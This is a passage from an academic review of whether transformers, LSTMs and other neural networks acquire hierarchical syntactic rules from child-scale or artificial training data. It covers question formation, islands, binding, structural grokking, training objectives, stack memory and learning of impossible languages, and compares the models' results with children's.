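| 100 million, Wikipedia | 60.4 | 77.5 | 60.7 | 65.7 |
| 5-gram model, 10 million, removed | 60.7 | 58.3 | 45.3 | 77.4 |
| Original GPT-2 | 78.7 | 95.1 | 77.5 | 43.6 |

All four scores in the first row are significantly above chance. Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can extract hierarchical regularities from indirect evidence alone, which challenges the view that innate syntax is the only route to these rules. But only questions and binding have direct evidence that a filter can remove, and the transformers scored lowest on those two rules, at 55.7% and 52.8%.

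More text helped with islands and binding, and on the whole with "wanna", so a statistical model that pools all four areas shows a clear benefit from larger corpora. On question formation, however, accuracy declined. Transformers trained on child-oriented text dropped from about 55% at 10 million words to 51.9% at 100 million, which is indistinguishable from chance. LSTMs, an older design that reads a sentence word by word and carries a running memory forward, dropped to 45.1%. The decline isn't purely an effect of quantity, because the 10-million-word transformers were smaller and the 100-million-word corpus contained more writing. Still, the networks did no better with the largest corpus, even though it included direct evidence.

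Removing direct evidence made no consistent difference at any size. With scores this close to 50%, the networks probably learned little about the question rule from either direct or indirect evidence. If a network had learned the rule, the same result would suggest that indirect evidence was enough. Yang and colleagues also suggest that, because the removed questions are complex, taking them out may leave simpler text that is easier to learn from.

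Yang and colleagues also write that child-oriented text beat Wikipedia on binding, question formation and "wanna". But in their results, models trained on Wikipedia were more accurate on question formation at every size, for both transformers and LSTMs. This may be because Wikipedia sentences average 23 words, compared with about seven or eight in the child-oriented text, so they have more room for clauses inside the subject. The difference on "wanna" is easier to explain because the word appears in only 0.011% of Wikipedia sentences.

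The next table sets transformers beside children, again in per cent. The 10- and 50-million-word networks had no direct evidence.

| Rule | Younger children | Older children | 10 million words | 50 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 38 (3;2 to 4;7) | 80 (4;7 to 5;11) | 55.7 | 53.8 | 51.9 |
| Islands like "after seeing Jack" | 67 (age 3) | 78 (age 4) | 73.5 | 91.3 | 94.3 |
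| Islands like "Ruth who helped the girl" | 55.3 (3 to 4) | 92.5 (4 to 5) | 37.4 | 41.6 | 65.4 |
| Binding | 57.5 (4 to 4;6) | 89.4 (6 to 6;6) | 52.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |

An age of 3;2 means three years and two months. The children produced sentences or acted out their meaning, while the networks only compared two sentences, so a difference of a few points between their scores means nothing. The trends are more informative. On three of the rules, children improved sharply within a year or two, a period in which they would hear roughly 7 to 14 million words. With ten times as much text, the networks improved slowly on two of those rules and not at all on questions.

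### What a 5-gram model can match

After training on 10 million words without direct evidence, the 5-gram model scored 60.7% on questions, five points above the transformer. With only four words of context, it cannot represent a clause, but it can use familiar word sequences. For example, the ungrammatical "Did the man who the boy see will leave?" contains "the boy see", which is rare because English normally requires "sees" or "saw".

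A learner can therefore reach 60% on these pairs without any hierarchical rule, so the transformer's 55.7% is not evidence that it learned one. The result also doesn't prove that the transformer relied on the same local sequences, because two learners can reach similar scores in different ways. The original GPT-2 scored 78.7%, so this type of network can do much better on these pairs with far more text.

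The 5-gram model also matched the transformer on "wanna" and came close on one kind of island, scoring 72.4% on pairs like "after seeing Jack" to the transformer's 73.5%. The "that" and "whether" pairs differ in only one word, so the frequency of that word can determine the result. A 5-gram model trained on 50 million words with direct evidence scored 100% on these pairs. After 10 million words, the transformer scored only 37.4% on island pairs like "What did Ruth who helped the girl like?", a failure that isn't visible in its average for islands.

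Binding is a better candidate for genuine learning, because the 5-gram models stayed below 50% on it while the transformers improved. But much of that improvement could also come from a linear rule that matches "himself" or "herself" to the nearest earlier noun. In the simpler set, this rule would choose correctly in sentences like "The boy said the girl likes herself." In the harder set, it would succeed on pairs like "The boy said John's sister likes herself" and fail on pairs like "The girl said that the man who saw the woman likes himself." After training on 100 million words, the transformers scored 91.1% on the simpler set and 55.1% on the harder one, roughly what this rule would produce.

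Child-scale text evidently contains useful cues to some of the four rules. A test can show that a network has learned hierarchy from these cues only if it includes pairs on which 5-gram models and nearest-noun rules fail.

### Learning from related sentences

Two studies from 2024 give clearer evidence that networks can learn from indirect evidence. Misra and Mahowald removed every example of the unusual English construction in "a beautiful five days", where "a" comes before a plural noun, from a training corpus. Networks trained on the remaining text still tended to prefer the construction to scrambled versions of it. More common phrases that also combine "a" with a plural, such as "a few days", contributed to this preference.

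Patil and colleagues applied the same method to many BLiMP constructions, including binding and islands. They filtered each construction out of the training text and retrained the networks, which still performed well on the missing construction. LSTMs did about as well as transformers on these tests, although transformers predicted text better overall.

Yang and colleagues object that some of these studies, including Patil and colleagues', used text written for adults, which may contain richer indirect evidence than a child hears, and that others did not test the classic disputed rules. With "a beautiful five days", related phrases give the learner evidence for the right answer. But when a learner is working out how to form questions, the linear rule also fits nearly every simple question it hears, so success on the first task doesn't guarantee success on the second.

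### Networks that followed word order

Yedetore and colleagues tested whether networks learn the question rule from child-directed speech. They trained LSTMs and transformers on about 8.6 million words from CHILDES, excluding the children's own speech, and used ten random seeds for each training setup. Both types of network predicted new speech better than a 5-gram model and did well on many of the minimal pairs in Zorro, so they had learned a good deal from the corpus.

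For the main test, Yedetore and colleagues gave the networks six versions of each question instead of two. They built the versions from a sentence such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try" by copying either the first or the main auxiliary to the front, then deleting the first, the main or neither from its original place. The correct question is "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?" The networks most often preferred "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which copies the first auxiliary to the front but deletes the main one.

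The correct version was the second least common choice. Two of the six versions involved only the main auxiliary, so a learner choosing at random would pick one of them a third of the time. LSTMs did so 26% of the time and transformers 27%. The version the networks chose most often differs from the correct question only in its first word, which repeats an auxiliary that appears later. A network might therefore have chosen it because of a bias toward repetition, without learning any rule about questions.

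In a second experiment, the networks received a statement and had to produce the matching question. One group learned only from 10,870 pairs of statements and questions, and another first learned to predict words in the full corpus. Yedetore and colleagues report that the networks failed to learn the hierarchical rule under either framing of the task and relied instead on word order and the identities of particular words. They conclude that children need stronger biases than these networks have, or information beyond the words.

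One reply is that the corpus was small, since a child hears 8.6 million words in about 15 months at the average rate, long before she forms such questions. But the transformers in POSH-BENCH did no better on questions when trained on 100 million words, which weakens this reply. Another reply is that the networks needed different training. Yang and colleagues list later studies that got better results with longer training, other training objectives or information about meaning, but most of them used artificial sentences. The results therefore suggest that standard networks do not learn such rules from transcripts, but they leave open whether a general learner with better training could.

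### Gaps that depend on other gaps

In "I know who you talked with yesterday", the word "who" stands for the person missing after "with". Linguists call "who" a filler and the empty position a gap. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy found that a filler raises the probability networks assign to a gap, but raises it less when the gap is inside an island, a phrase where such gaps are normally unacceptable. They concluded that a learner with no linguistic bias can acquire these rules from text. Lan and colleagues accept that networks succeed in simple cases, but tested two exceptions in which a second gap makes the first one acceptable.

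The first exception is the parasitic gap. English allows "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon", where the person is missing after both "to" and "annoy". Filling the second gap, as in "annoy you soon", makes the sentence ungrammatical. The second exception, across-the-board movement, involves two joined clauses. "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon" is grammatical, but "annoy you soon" would again be wrong.

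Lan and colleagues measured surprisal at the point where the sentences diverge. For each pair, they calculated

Δ = surprisal of "you" − surprisal of "soon".

A positive Δ means that the network gives the gap the higher probability, which is correct when there is a filler. A second, more lenient test compares Δ with its value in a sentence without a filler, such as "I know that John's talking to Mary is going to annoy…" Suppose Δ is −3 bits with the filler and −8 without it. The network still gives the wrong word the higher probability, but it passes the lenient test because the filler raises Δ by 5 bits.

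They tested seven models on thousands of sentences. On the direct test, GPT-3, trained on about 114 billion tokens, scored highest, at 40.9% for parasitic gaps and 71.6% for across-the-board movement. The best scores among the other models were 18.1% and 30.1%, respectively. On the lenient test, GPT-3 and GPT-J, another model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, scored high, but GPT-2, trained on about 8 billion, stayed below 80%. A transformer trained on 90 million words of Wikipedia passed 14.4% of the parasitic-gap tests and 56.7% of the across-the-board tests.

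Lan and colleagues added 200 simple example sentences to the Wikipedia corpus and retrained that transformer to test whether the problem was the network or its training text. Its lenient scores rose to 65.5% and 97.2%. Lan and colleagues tentatively infer that the original text contained too little evidence, and that people who master these constructions must have a helpful innate bias.

The improvement is large for so few sentences. In POSH-BENCH, by contrast, up to about 3,000 natural examples in 10 million words did not improve question formation. The difference may be due to the examples Lan and colleagues used, which they made from templates like those in the test. Many began with the same words, "I know who John", so the network may have learned a narrow pattern. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a network could pass the lenient test just by learning that "who" makes "soon" more likely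 anywhere in the sentence. On the direct test, the retrained network still preferred the wrong continuation in about 95% of the parasitic-gap pairs. They also retrained only one network, with one random seed.

The argument also depends on when people learn these constructions. Lan and colleagues infer an innate bias from what adults know, and adults have heard and read far more than a five-year-old. A fair comparison might therefore train the network on a few hundred million words. GPT-2 was trained on many times that amount and still did only moderately well, so the extra data would not remove the problem for networks of this type.

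Chang and colleagues (2025) obtained another negative result with networks trained on 10 to 100 million words of BabyLM text. According to Yang and colleagues, these networks failed to learn the island constraints that rule out "What did the girl see whether he likes?" and "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" The POSH-BENCH transformers scored between about 70% and 94% on these types. Yang and colleagues note that Chang's team used a stricter test. Applying the stricter test to the POSH-BENCH networks would show how much of their success depends on local word sequences, which are enough for a 5-gram model to score above 70% on both types.

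## When two rules fit the data, which one does a network choose?

Researchers who train networks on natural text can never be sure that they have removed every sentence that distinguishes the linear rule from the hierarchical one, so some generate the text themselves. They write a small artificial grammar, train a network only on questions that fit both rules, and then have it form questions for which the rules give different results. Because the training questions fit both rules, the network's answers reveal its inductive bias.

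### An ambiguous training set

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, created the version that most later studies use. Their grammar has 75 words and produces sentences like "The newts do see my yak who does fly." Each training example is a statement followed by a marker for whether the network should copy the statement or turn it into a question. In the question examples, the first auxiliary is always the main one. The copying examples also include statements like "The newts who don't fly do see my yak," so the network encounters auxiliaries inside the subject but is never trained to turn such a statement into a question.

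In the test, the network must produce those questions. The two auxiliaries always differ, so the first word of the answer shows which rule the network followed. "Do the newts who don't fly see my yak?" follows the hierarchical rule, and a question that starts with "Don't" follows the linear one. McCoy and colleagues scored only this first word because most networks made unrelated errors later in the sentence. A network scores 100% if it follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it follows the linear one.

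A second task tests whether a network's preference for one kind of rule is general. The network has to put "My zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject, which gives "swims", while the other rule makes it agree with the nearest noun, which gives "swim". Both rules produce the same verb in the training examples for this task. A network with a general bias towards hierarchy should choose the hierarchical rule on both tasks.

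### Networks with built-in trees

McCoy and colleagues studied sequence-to-sequence networks, in which one part reads the statement word by word and a second part writes the answer. They combined three recurrent designs, including the LSTM, with different versions of attention, which lets the second part look back at the words of the statement, and trained each combination with 100 random seeds. Eight of the nine combinations learned the training task, but only two of those preferred the hierarchical rule for questions, with median scores of 78% and 64%. On the tense task, every sequence network followed the nearest noun.

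Some of the differences had no obvious connection to grammar. The design that scored 78%, the GRU, keeps the numbers in its memory within a fixed range, while those in an LSTM can keep growing. When McCoy and colleagues limited the LSTM's memory in the same way, its score rose from 5% to 43%. Removing the limit from the GRU lowered its score from 78% to 54%. They suggest that a number that can keep growing works as a word counter, which gives the network easy access to linear positions.

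Only one type of network followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks, scoring 99% on questions and 94% on tense. It combined words into phrases in the order given by the correct parse tree, a diagram of the sentence's phrases, and also used a correct tree to produce its answer. With incorrect trees, its scores fell to 5% and 7%. A sequence network whose input had brackets marking the correct phrases scored only 35% and 0%.

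The tree network's bias was a soft preference, since it learned the linear rule perfectly when the training questions clearly followed that rule. McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like generalization might require syntactic structure in the architecture, at least when a network learns from text alone. But their tree network was given the correct parse of every sentence, which is a large part of what a child has to discover, and researchers later found several ways to get the hierarchical rule without supplying parses.

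### Training beyond a perfect score

Transformers also seemed to follow the linear rule at first. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) argued that earlier studies had stopped training too soon. Researchers commonly stop when a network no longer improves on new examples of the kind it has trained on. At that point, the paper's transformers averaged less than 40% on the separating questions. By 300,000 weight updates, the average had risen to nearly 90%. On the tense task, it rose from less than 50% to nearly 80%.

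Murty and colleagues call this structural grokking, after grokking, the existing name for cases in which a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. They trained networks of 2 to 10 layers, with ten seeds for each depth, and those of intermediate depth learned the hierarchical rule most often. Earlier studies had mostly used one to three layers or twelve, which may also have contributed to their negative results.

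Murty and colleagues then measured how closely a tree could approximate each network's internal calculations. Networks of the depth that generalized best also had the most tree-like calculations. Even in networks that failed the test, though, the best-fitting trees were close to the correct parses. A network can therefore represent phrases fairly well and still not use them to form questions.

### The effect of the training objective

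Long training alone is not enough to make a network generalize hierarchically. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) compared five training objectives on five tasks, generally with 300,000 updates, or 24 passes through the training examples. Only language modelling, predicting each word from the words before it, led to strong hierarchical generalization on all five tasks. It averaged about 75% on English questions.

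The objectives differ in which prediction errors they penalize. One training example consists of "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", the question marker and the matching question, for a total of 21 items including punctuation. Language modelling penalizes errors on all 21, while the sequence-to-sequence objective penalizes errors only on the 10 items of the question. Ahuja and colleagues varied the size of the networks for the other four objectives, but none of these objectives matched language modelling on English questions, and the closest averaged 60%.

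A GRU, which is a recurrent network, also learned the hierarchical rule for questions when trained on language modelling but not when trained with the sequence-to-sequence objective. McCoy and colleagues' results for sequence networks therefore depended partly on the training objective.

One plausible reason is that, in the copying examples, a network can repeat a statement's words without representing how they fit together. To predict the statement, it has to determine which auxiliary can follow "The newts who don't fly", and phrase structure helps with that. However, on German questions and on turning active sentences into passive ones, some networks did just as well when they were penalized only for errors in the answer, provided that they still processed all the text from left to right.

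### Both rules in one network

Ahuja and colleagues also looked for the two rules inside the trained networks. A transformer has many attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. After 15,000 updates, one network scored 30% on separating questions. Switching off one set of heads raised its score to 100%. Switching off a different set lowered it to 0%, although the network still scored 100% on ordinary questions.

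Ahuja and colleagues could find a part of the network that followed the linear rule after about 6,000 updates, and a part that followed the hierarchical rule after about 9,000, when the whole network still scored only 5%. Both parts were still present at the end of training. This helps explain late generalization, because the balance between them can change without affecting performance on the training questions. When the researchers added 10,000 examples that separate the two rules to the original 100,000, they could no longer find a part that followed the linear rule.

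They found neither part in untrained networks, so the search did not create them. But they also did not find them in trained networks with only one head per layer, even though these networks averaged about 70% on separating questions. So a network can also reach an intermediate score without competition between two sets of heads.

### When the hierarchical grammar is simpler

A language model has to predict whole sentences, so the relevant comparison is between whole grammars, not just the two question rules. Ahuja and colleagues applied Perfors and colleagues' Bayesian method to a task in which a verb must agree with a noun.

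Their linear grammar builds a sentence from left to right. Each rule adds one word and determines which rules can apply next. It cannot finish a phrase and then return to the surrounding sentence, so it needs a separate copy of its noun-phrase rules for each different way the sentence can continue afterward. Suppose noun phrases take six rules to describe. A hierarchical grammar includes them once and adds one rule for each position where a noun phrase can appear. If noun phrases appear only as subjects, the linear grammar needs 6 rules and the hierarchical one needs 7. If they appear in four positions, the linear grammar needs 4 × 6 = 24 rules and the hierarchical one needs 6 + 4 = 10.

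The grammars that Ahuja and colleagues wrote show the same effect. For a rich corpus with 120 sentence patterns, including clauses inside subjects and objects, the hierarchical grammar has 38 rules and the linear one has 63. For a poor corpus with 12 patterns, the hierarchical grammar has 21 rules and the linear one has 22. The table gives the logarithms of each grammar's prior, which is higher for simpler grammars, and its likelihood, which is higher when the grammar fits the corpus better. The grammars are ranked by the sum of these two values, and sums closer to zero are better.

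| Grammar | Rich corpus: prior | Likelihood | Sum | Poor corpus: prior | Likelihood | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| List of complete patterns | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −281 | −30 | −311 |
| Any word type can follow any other | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −51 | −121 | −172 |

On the rich corpus, the hierarchical grammar fits slightly worse than the linear one but is so much simpler that it scores much better overall. On the poor corpus, it still scores better than the linear grammar, but the grammar that lets any word type follow any other scores better than both. With so few patterns, the benefit of describing phrases does not outweigh the complexity of the extra rules.

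Transformers behaved accordingly. Those trained on the rich corpus made the main verb agree with its subject nearly 100% of the time. Those trained on the poor corpus did so about 50% of the time, which is what we would expect from a learner whose grammar does not connect verbs with nouns at all. A network could also get every main verb right by making it agree with the first noun in the sentence, so Ahuja and colleagues checked all the verbs in each sentence. The first-noun shortcut got every verb right in only 33% of sentences, and the transformers did much better.

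This is good evidence that the hierarchical rule can be the simpler choice for a learner that has to predict whole sentences, but weaker evidence that transformers choose it for that reason. The comparison covers only two corpora and one task. Ahuja and colleagues describe the result as a correlation and do not claim that the networks contain these grammars.

### The sentences that favour hierarchy

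In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) object that the simplicity account does not explain why the hierarchical rule appears late or why some runs never learn it. They looked for the answer in the training data, keeping the ambiguous questions the same and changing only the statements that the network had to copy. They trained networks from 50 random seeds on each version.

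The important sentences were those with centre embedding, in which a clause interrupts the main clause, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table." To predict "are", a network has to connect it with "keys", however long the clause between them is. When the extra clause comes at the end of the sentence, the subject stays close to its verb, so nearby words are usually enough to predict the verb. None of the 50 runs without centre-embedded statements learned the hierarchical rule for questions, but most runs did when all the statements were centre-embedded.

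These statements are indirect evidence because none of them is a question. The networks applied what they had learned about statements to questions they had never seen. Qin and colleagues compare this to the linguist David Lightfoot's argument that a child can learn a rule from simple examples if the rest of her input is rich enough.

The outcome was very sensitive to the mixture. Replacing just 1% of the centre-embedded statements with ones whose extra clause came at the end made the networks considerably less likely to follow the hierarchical rule. When only 1% of the statements were centre-embedded, the networks consistently followed the linear rule. When that 1% was removed, they followed neither rule and scored about 25%, the level expected from guessing among four auxiliaries.

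The variety of sentence structures had a separate effect. Qin and colleagues kept the number of centre-embedded statements at 50,000 but changed how many structures they contained. With fewer than 5 structures, the networks memorized them, forming correct questions from statements with familiar structures but guessing on very different ones. Between 5 and 20 structures, training was unstable. With at least 50, the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

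These findings suggest one reason why networks trained on child-directed speech failed to learn the question rule in Yedetore and colleagues' experiments. The sentences in CHILDES are short, which makes a clause inside the subject unlikely. But centre-embedded statements made up half of Qin and colleagues' most successful training sets, a much larger share than any child is likely to hear. The experiments show that this type of sentence can produce a hierarchical bias, but not how many of them a learner needs in ordinary speech.

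### Preferences from pretraining

A network can also acquire the bias before it sees the ambiguous task. In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned four models already trained on large amounts of natural text and compared them with small networks trained from scratch. The table gives the percentage of cases that separate the two rules in which each model moved the correct auxiliary or, when forming a passive sentence, the correct noun.

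| Model | English questions | German questions | English passives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer from scratch | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| LSTM from scratch | 11 | 33 | 5 |
| T5 | 87 | – | 100 |
| mT5 (multilingual) | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| BART | 96 | – | 100 |
| mBART (multilingual) | 59 | 82 | 80 |

The models had apparently learned something about sentence structure that guided how they interpreted the new examples. Their architecture does not explain the advantage, because the same models relied mainly on linear rules when Mueller and colleagues replaced their trained weights with random ones. Familiar word combinations are also an unlikely explanation, since the test sentences described unusual events such as yaks entertaining newts.

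However, the pretraining text was much larger than a child's input and probably contained questions that distinguish the two rules. The experiment therefore shows what bias a pretrained model has when it learns a new task, but not whether it could have acquired that bias without direct evidence. Mueller and colleagues also cite 2020 work by Warstadt and others, which found that models need large amounts of text to learn many hierarchical generalizations.

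Ahuja and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Mueller and Linzen in which pretraining on either Wikipedia or CHILDES gave transformers a hierarchical bias, and CHILDES required orders of magnitude less text. This seems to conflict with Yedetore and colleagues' failure using CHILDES. The two studies used different types of network, so the conflict may come from the models or their training rather than from the speech.

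The bias left by pretraining may also be less abstract than a general preference for hierarchy. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained networks on one language and then on English text in which verbs could agree with either the subject or the nearest noun. The first language contained sentences that favoured the hierarchical rule in only one of the two conditions. If networks learn from the first language that grammar depends on phrases, those sentences should improve agreement in English.

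Training on another language first helped only slightly. On the main test, where guessing scores 50%, accuracy rose from 52.8% to 54.5% with German as the first language, by 1.0 points with Russian and by 0.5 points with Japanese. With English in both phases, it rose from 56.0% to 61.5%. But when Yamaguchi and colleagues gave the English words different codes in the two phases, so that the network could not recognize them as the same words, the benefit disappeared. Most of the benefit therefore depended on shared vocabulary. A child who understood that language in general is hierarchical would not depend on shared vocabulary in this way.

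### A stack instead of a parse tree

A network's architecture can bias it towards hierarchy even if the network isn't given the correct parse. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) added a stack to transformers and recurrent networks. A stack is a memory in which the last item stored is the first one retrieved. While reading "The salamanders who do sleep don't amuse my newt," a network could store information about the salamanders, process the clause about sleeping and then retrieve that information when it reached "don't".

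The network learns for itself what to store and when to retrieve it. At each word, it assigns weights to the possible operations, and training adjusts those weights along with all the others. DuSell and Cotterell's more powerful version, the nondeterministic stack, tracks many possible sequences of operations at once, so it does not have to settle on one analysis of a sentence too early.

They trained small networks of about 200,000 weights until they stopped improving on ordinary examples, without the long extra training that Murty and colleagues used. They also measured how much probability each network gave to the complete question, as well as to its first word. On English questions, averaged over five runs, this made a large difference:

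| Transformer | Correct first word | Complete question, hierarchical rule | Complete question, linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stack | 65% | 0.5% | 11% |
| One nondeterministic stack layer | 73% | 32% | 2% |
| Two nondeterministic stack layers | 86% | 19% | 7% |

The ordinary transformer seems to favour the hierarchical rule when judged only on the first word of the question, but it almost never produces the whole question correctly. Many studies in this area report results only for the first word, so their scores can overstate how well a network has learned the rule. McCoy and colleagues saw the same problem. Their tree network produced 69% of the complete questions correctly, while all their other networks scored close to zero.

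The stack did not lead to hierarchical choices on every task. When the networks had to choose between "do" and "does" in the present tense, the best stack network gave 42% of its probability to whole sentences that followed the hierarchical rule and 52% to those that followed the linear one. The ordinary transformer did worse, giving them 15% and 85%. Results also varied a good deal between runs, and each design had only five runs. The experiment shows that a suitable memory can strengthen the hierarchical preference without any information about the correct phrases, but not that the preference is as general as a child's.

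### Averages that describe no network

In McCoy and colleagues' study, one recurrent design scored from 17% to 90% depending only on the random seed. In Ahuja and colleagues' study, language modelling averaged about 75%, but some runs reached 100% and others did much worse.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained networks from 80 random seeds in each condition to study this variation. In one comparison, 90% of the copied statements favoured the hierarchical rule. Most three-layer networks scored around 70%, which suggests that they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, and some scored 0%. If 56 of 80 networks scored 100% and the other 24 scored 0%, the average would also be 70%, although no individual network would have scored 70%.

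Changing the data altered the share of runs that ended with each rule. When only 10% of the statements favoured the hierarchical rule, some networks scored 0% and others between 80% and 100%. Even when all the statements favoured it, some runs ended with the linear rule. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these statements may not have been varied enough, which would fit Qin and colleagues' results.

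Scoring each answer as right or wrong can create artificial clusters, so Zhao and colleagues also measured how much probability the networks gave to the correct questions. The networks still fell into two groups. Performance on the training task does not reveal this division. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, every run answered ordinary questions perfectly, and the training loss fell in much the same way for all seeds.

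Some runs never settled on a rule. Qin and colleagues tested their networks every 2,000 updates and found that scores on separating questions could swing widely throughout training. In stable runs, the final score was close to either 0% or 100%, whatever the mixture of statements. A network with an intermediate score on a single test might therefore have answered quite differently a few thousand updates earlier.

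### What a transformer's bias can mean

McCoy and colleagues asked which architectures have a hierarchical bias. The later results show that architecture alone does not determine which rule a network learns. The same transformer architecture can follow the linear rule after short training and the hierarchical rule after long training. A different objective or a small change in the copied statements can also switch the rule it follows.

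We can still define the bias precisely if we include these conditions. For a particular architecture, objective, training set and length of training, it is the probability that a run will end with each rule:

P(rule | architecture, objective, data, training length).

The probability is over random seeds. If 60 of 80 runs learn the hierarchical rule, the training setup favours it by about three to one, although each finished network may follow one rule without exception. Researchers can compare two architectures by keeping everything else the same, but the result may not hold for other data or another objective.

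This definition also makes the comparison with children more demanding. Children rarely make the errors that the linear rule predicts, so in a model of language learning, nearly every run should learn the hierarchical rule. If only three runs in four learn it, the setup has a clear bias towards hierarchy, but a quarter of its learners still have the wrong grammar. Stronger innate preferences could produce the agreement among children, but Qin and colleagues' experiments suggest that varied input might contribute too.

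## Do networks find unnatural languages harder to learn?

A learner that favours some grammars must disfavour others, because the prior probabilities of all the grammars it can represent add up to 1. In Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?* (2025), the linguist Tim Hunter similarly argues that if people are hardwired to learn certain things, they must also be hardwired not to learn others. Researchers can therefore test for bias by training a network on an impossible language, an invented language that breaks patterns thought to hold in every human language. A network with human-like biases should struggle to learn it.

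*No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) contrasts this test with ordinary benchmarks, which check whether networks succeed where people do. A network could match people on English and still learn languages that no child would acquire from the same input. Chomsky and two co-authors made this criticism of ChatGPT in *The New York Times* in 2023, calling such programs "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible" (quoted in Bowers and Mitchell, 2025, *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*).

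The debate often merges three claims: that networks can learn impossible languages, that they learn them more slowly than real ones, and that they find them hard for the same reasons people do. The first two are compatible, because a soft preference against a language would slow learning without preventing it. The third can't be shown without evidence of what people find hard.

### How people handle unnatural rules

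Mitchell and Bowers (2020), in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, describe a 1993 study of human learners by Smith and colleagues. The researchers taught an invented language, Epun, to Christopher, who had an exceptional gift for languages, and to a group of ordinary adults. Everyone mastered the natural rules. Only the ordinary adults eventually learned to express negation by reversing the subject and the verb, and nobody learned to mark emphasis on the third word of a sentence. Smith and colleagues concluded that Christopher relied entirely on his language faculty, while the others could also use general reasoning.

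In 2003, Musso and colleagues, who included the linguist Andrea Moro, taught German speakers versions of Italian and Japanese that mixed real rules with unnatural ones. One unnatural rule formed questions by reversing the word order of the statement, and another put the negative word after the third word of the sentence. The learners mastered both kinds of rule but responded faster with the natural ones. Activity in Broca's area, a brain region involved in language, accompanied the learning of natural rules, but people who did better on the unnatural rules had less activity there. *Large language models are not about natural language* (Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, 2025) cites this study and a 2002 one with invented languages as evidence that the human brain distinguishes possible from impossible languages.

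But these experiments do not show that people cannot learn impossible languages. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, point out that Musso's participants learned the impossible Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. Adults failed to learn a rule about the third word in one experiment but learned such a rule in the other. The participants also already spoke a language whose rules depend on phrases. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, note that such experiments cannot avoid this influence, and that exposing children only to impossible languages would be deeply unethical. Therefore, the main evidence that counting rules are impossible is that linguists know of no human language that has them.

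### Agreement in altered sentences

Mitchell and Bowers trained LSTMs on about 90 million words of Wikipedia, altered in one of three ways. They inserted a marker at a random point in each sentence, then either reversed the remaining words, repeated a random word 23 times before continuing, or replaced each remaining word according to a fixed list. The networks then had to choose between singular and plural verbs. In the repetition test, "The dog barks" became "The dog", the marker, 23 copies of "bark" and then "barks", so the network had to count the copies to know when the sentence resumed.

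The networks chose correctly 79.3% of the time both in ordinary English and with reversal, 75.6% with replaced words and 73.2% with repetition. None of the differences was statistically significant. Mitchell and Bowers concluded that the networks lacked a bias towards the kinds of grammar found in human languages.

The experiment is good evidence that networks can learn unnatural patterns, but weak evidence about how easily they learn them. The networks went through the training text 40 times before the test, which would hide a difference in learning speed. The averages also had standard errors of up to 4.6 points, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference in accuracy.

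### English shuffled, reversed and counted

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, followed the learning process itself. They rewrote the BabyLM corpus in different ways and trained GPT-2 networks on each version, with five random seeds per language. The table shows the main changes, simplified to whole words. (The actual program moved tokens.)

| Change | "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" becomes |
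|---|---|
| Random shuffle, different for every sentence | messy his He bookshelf very cleans |
| Fixed shuffle, one arbitrary order for each sentence length | very He bookshelf cleans messy his |
| Local shuffle, the same order in every block of three | his He cleans bookshelf very messy |
| Even-odd shuffle, every other word first | He his messy cleans very bookshelf |
| Partial reversal, after a randomly placed marker R | He cleans his R bookshelf messy very |
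| Full reversal | bookshelf messy very his cleans He |
| Counting rule, verb ending S four words late | He clean his very messy bookshelf S |

Each group of languages had a control close to English. For the counting rule, the control put the ending directly after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf". At intervals during training, Kallini and colleagues measured perplexity on 10,000 new sentences changed in the same way as the training sentences.

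Clear differences appeared after about 500 updates. The random shuffle had the highest perplexity, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the local ones, where smaller blocks gave lower perplexity. Ordinary English had the lowest perplexity of this group throughout training. The reversed languages were much closer to their control, and the counting languages barely differed from theirs.

Average perplexity can hide a problem with one small ending, so Kallini and colleagues also measured surprisal at the ending. Surprisal was lowest in the control, where the ending followed the verb. Networks trained on the counting languages still learned to expect the ending in the right place, but less confidently. They did better when the rule counted tokens than when it counted words, which makes sense because networks process text as tokens.

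### Which languages make a fair test?

Higher perplexity does not always mean that a learner is doing badly. Suppose a rule f turns every English sentence s into a different new sentence f(s). Then

P(f(s)) = P(s),

so a perfect learner would have the same total surprisal in both languages. Reversal and the fixed shuffles work this way, and any difference in their perplexity reflects how hard the language is for that learner. With a random shuffle, the six words in the table can appear in 720 orders. Choosing one at random adds up to 9.5 bits, or about 1.6 bits per word, which would triple the perplexity even for a perfect learner.

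Bowers and Mitchell object that the random shuffle contains no structure to learn, and that the fixed shuffle is effectively a separate random language for each sentence length, so any learner would find it harder than a single language. A next-word model has a further disadvantage because it must predict the first words of a sentence without being given the sentence's length. These objections are convincing for the two hardest languages, but they don't explain why the local and even-odd shuffles, which each follow one short rule, were also harder than English.

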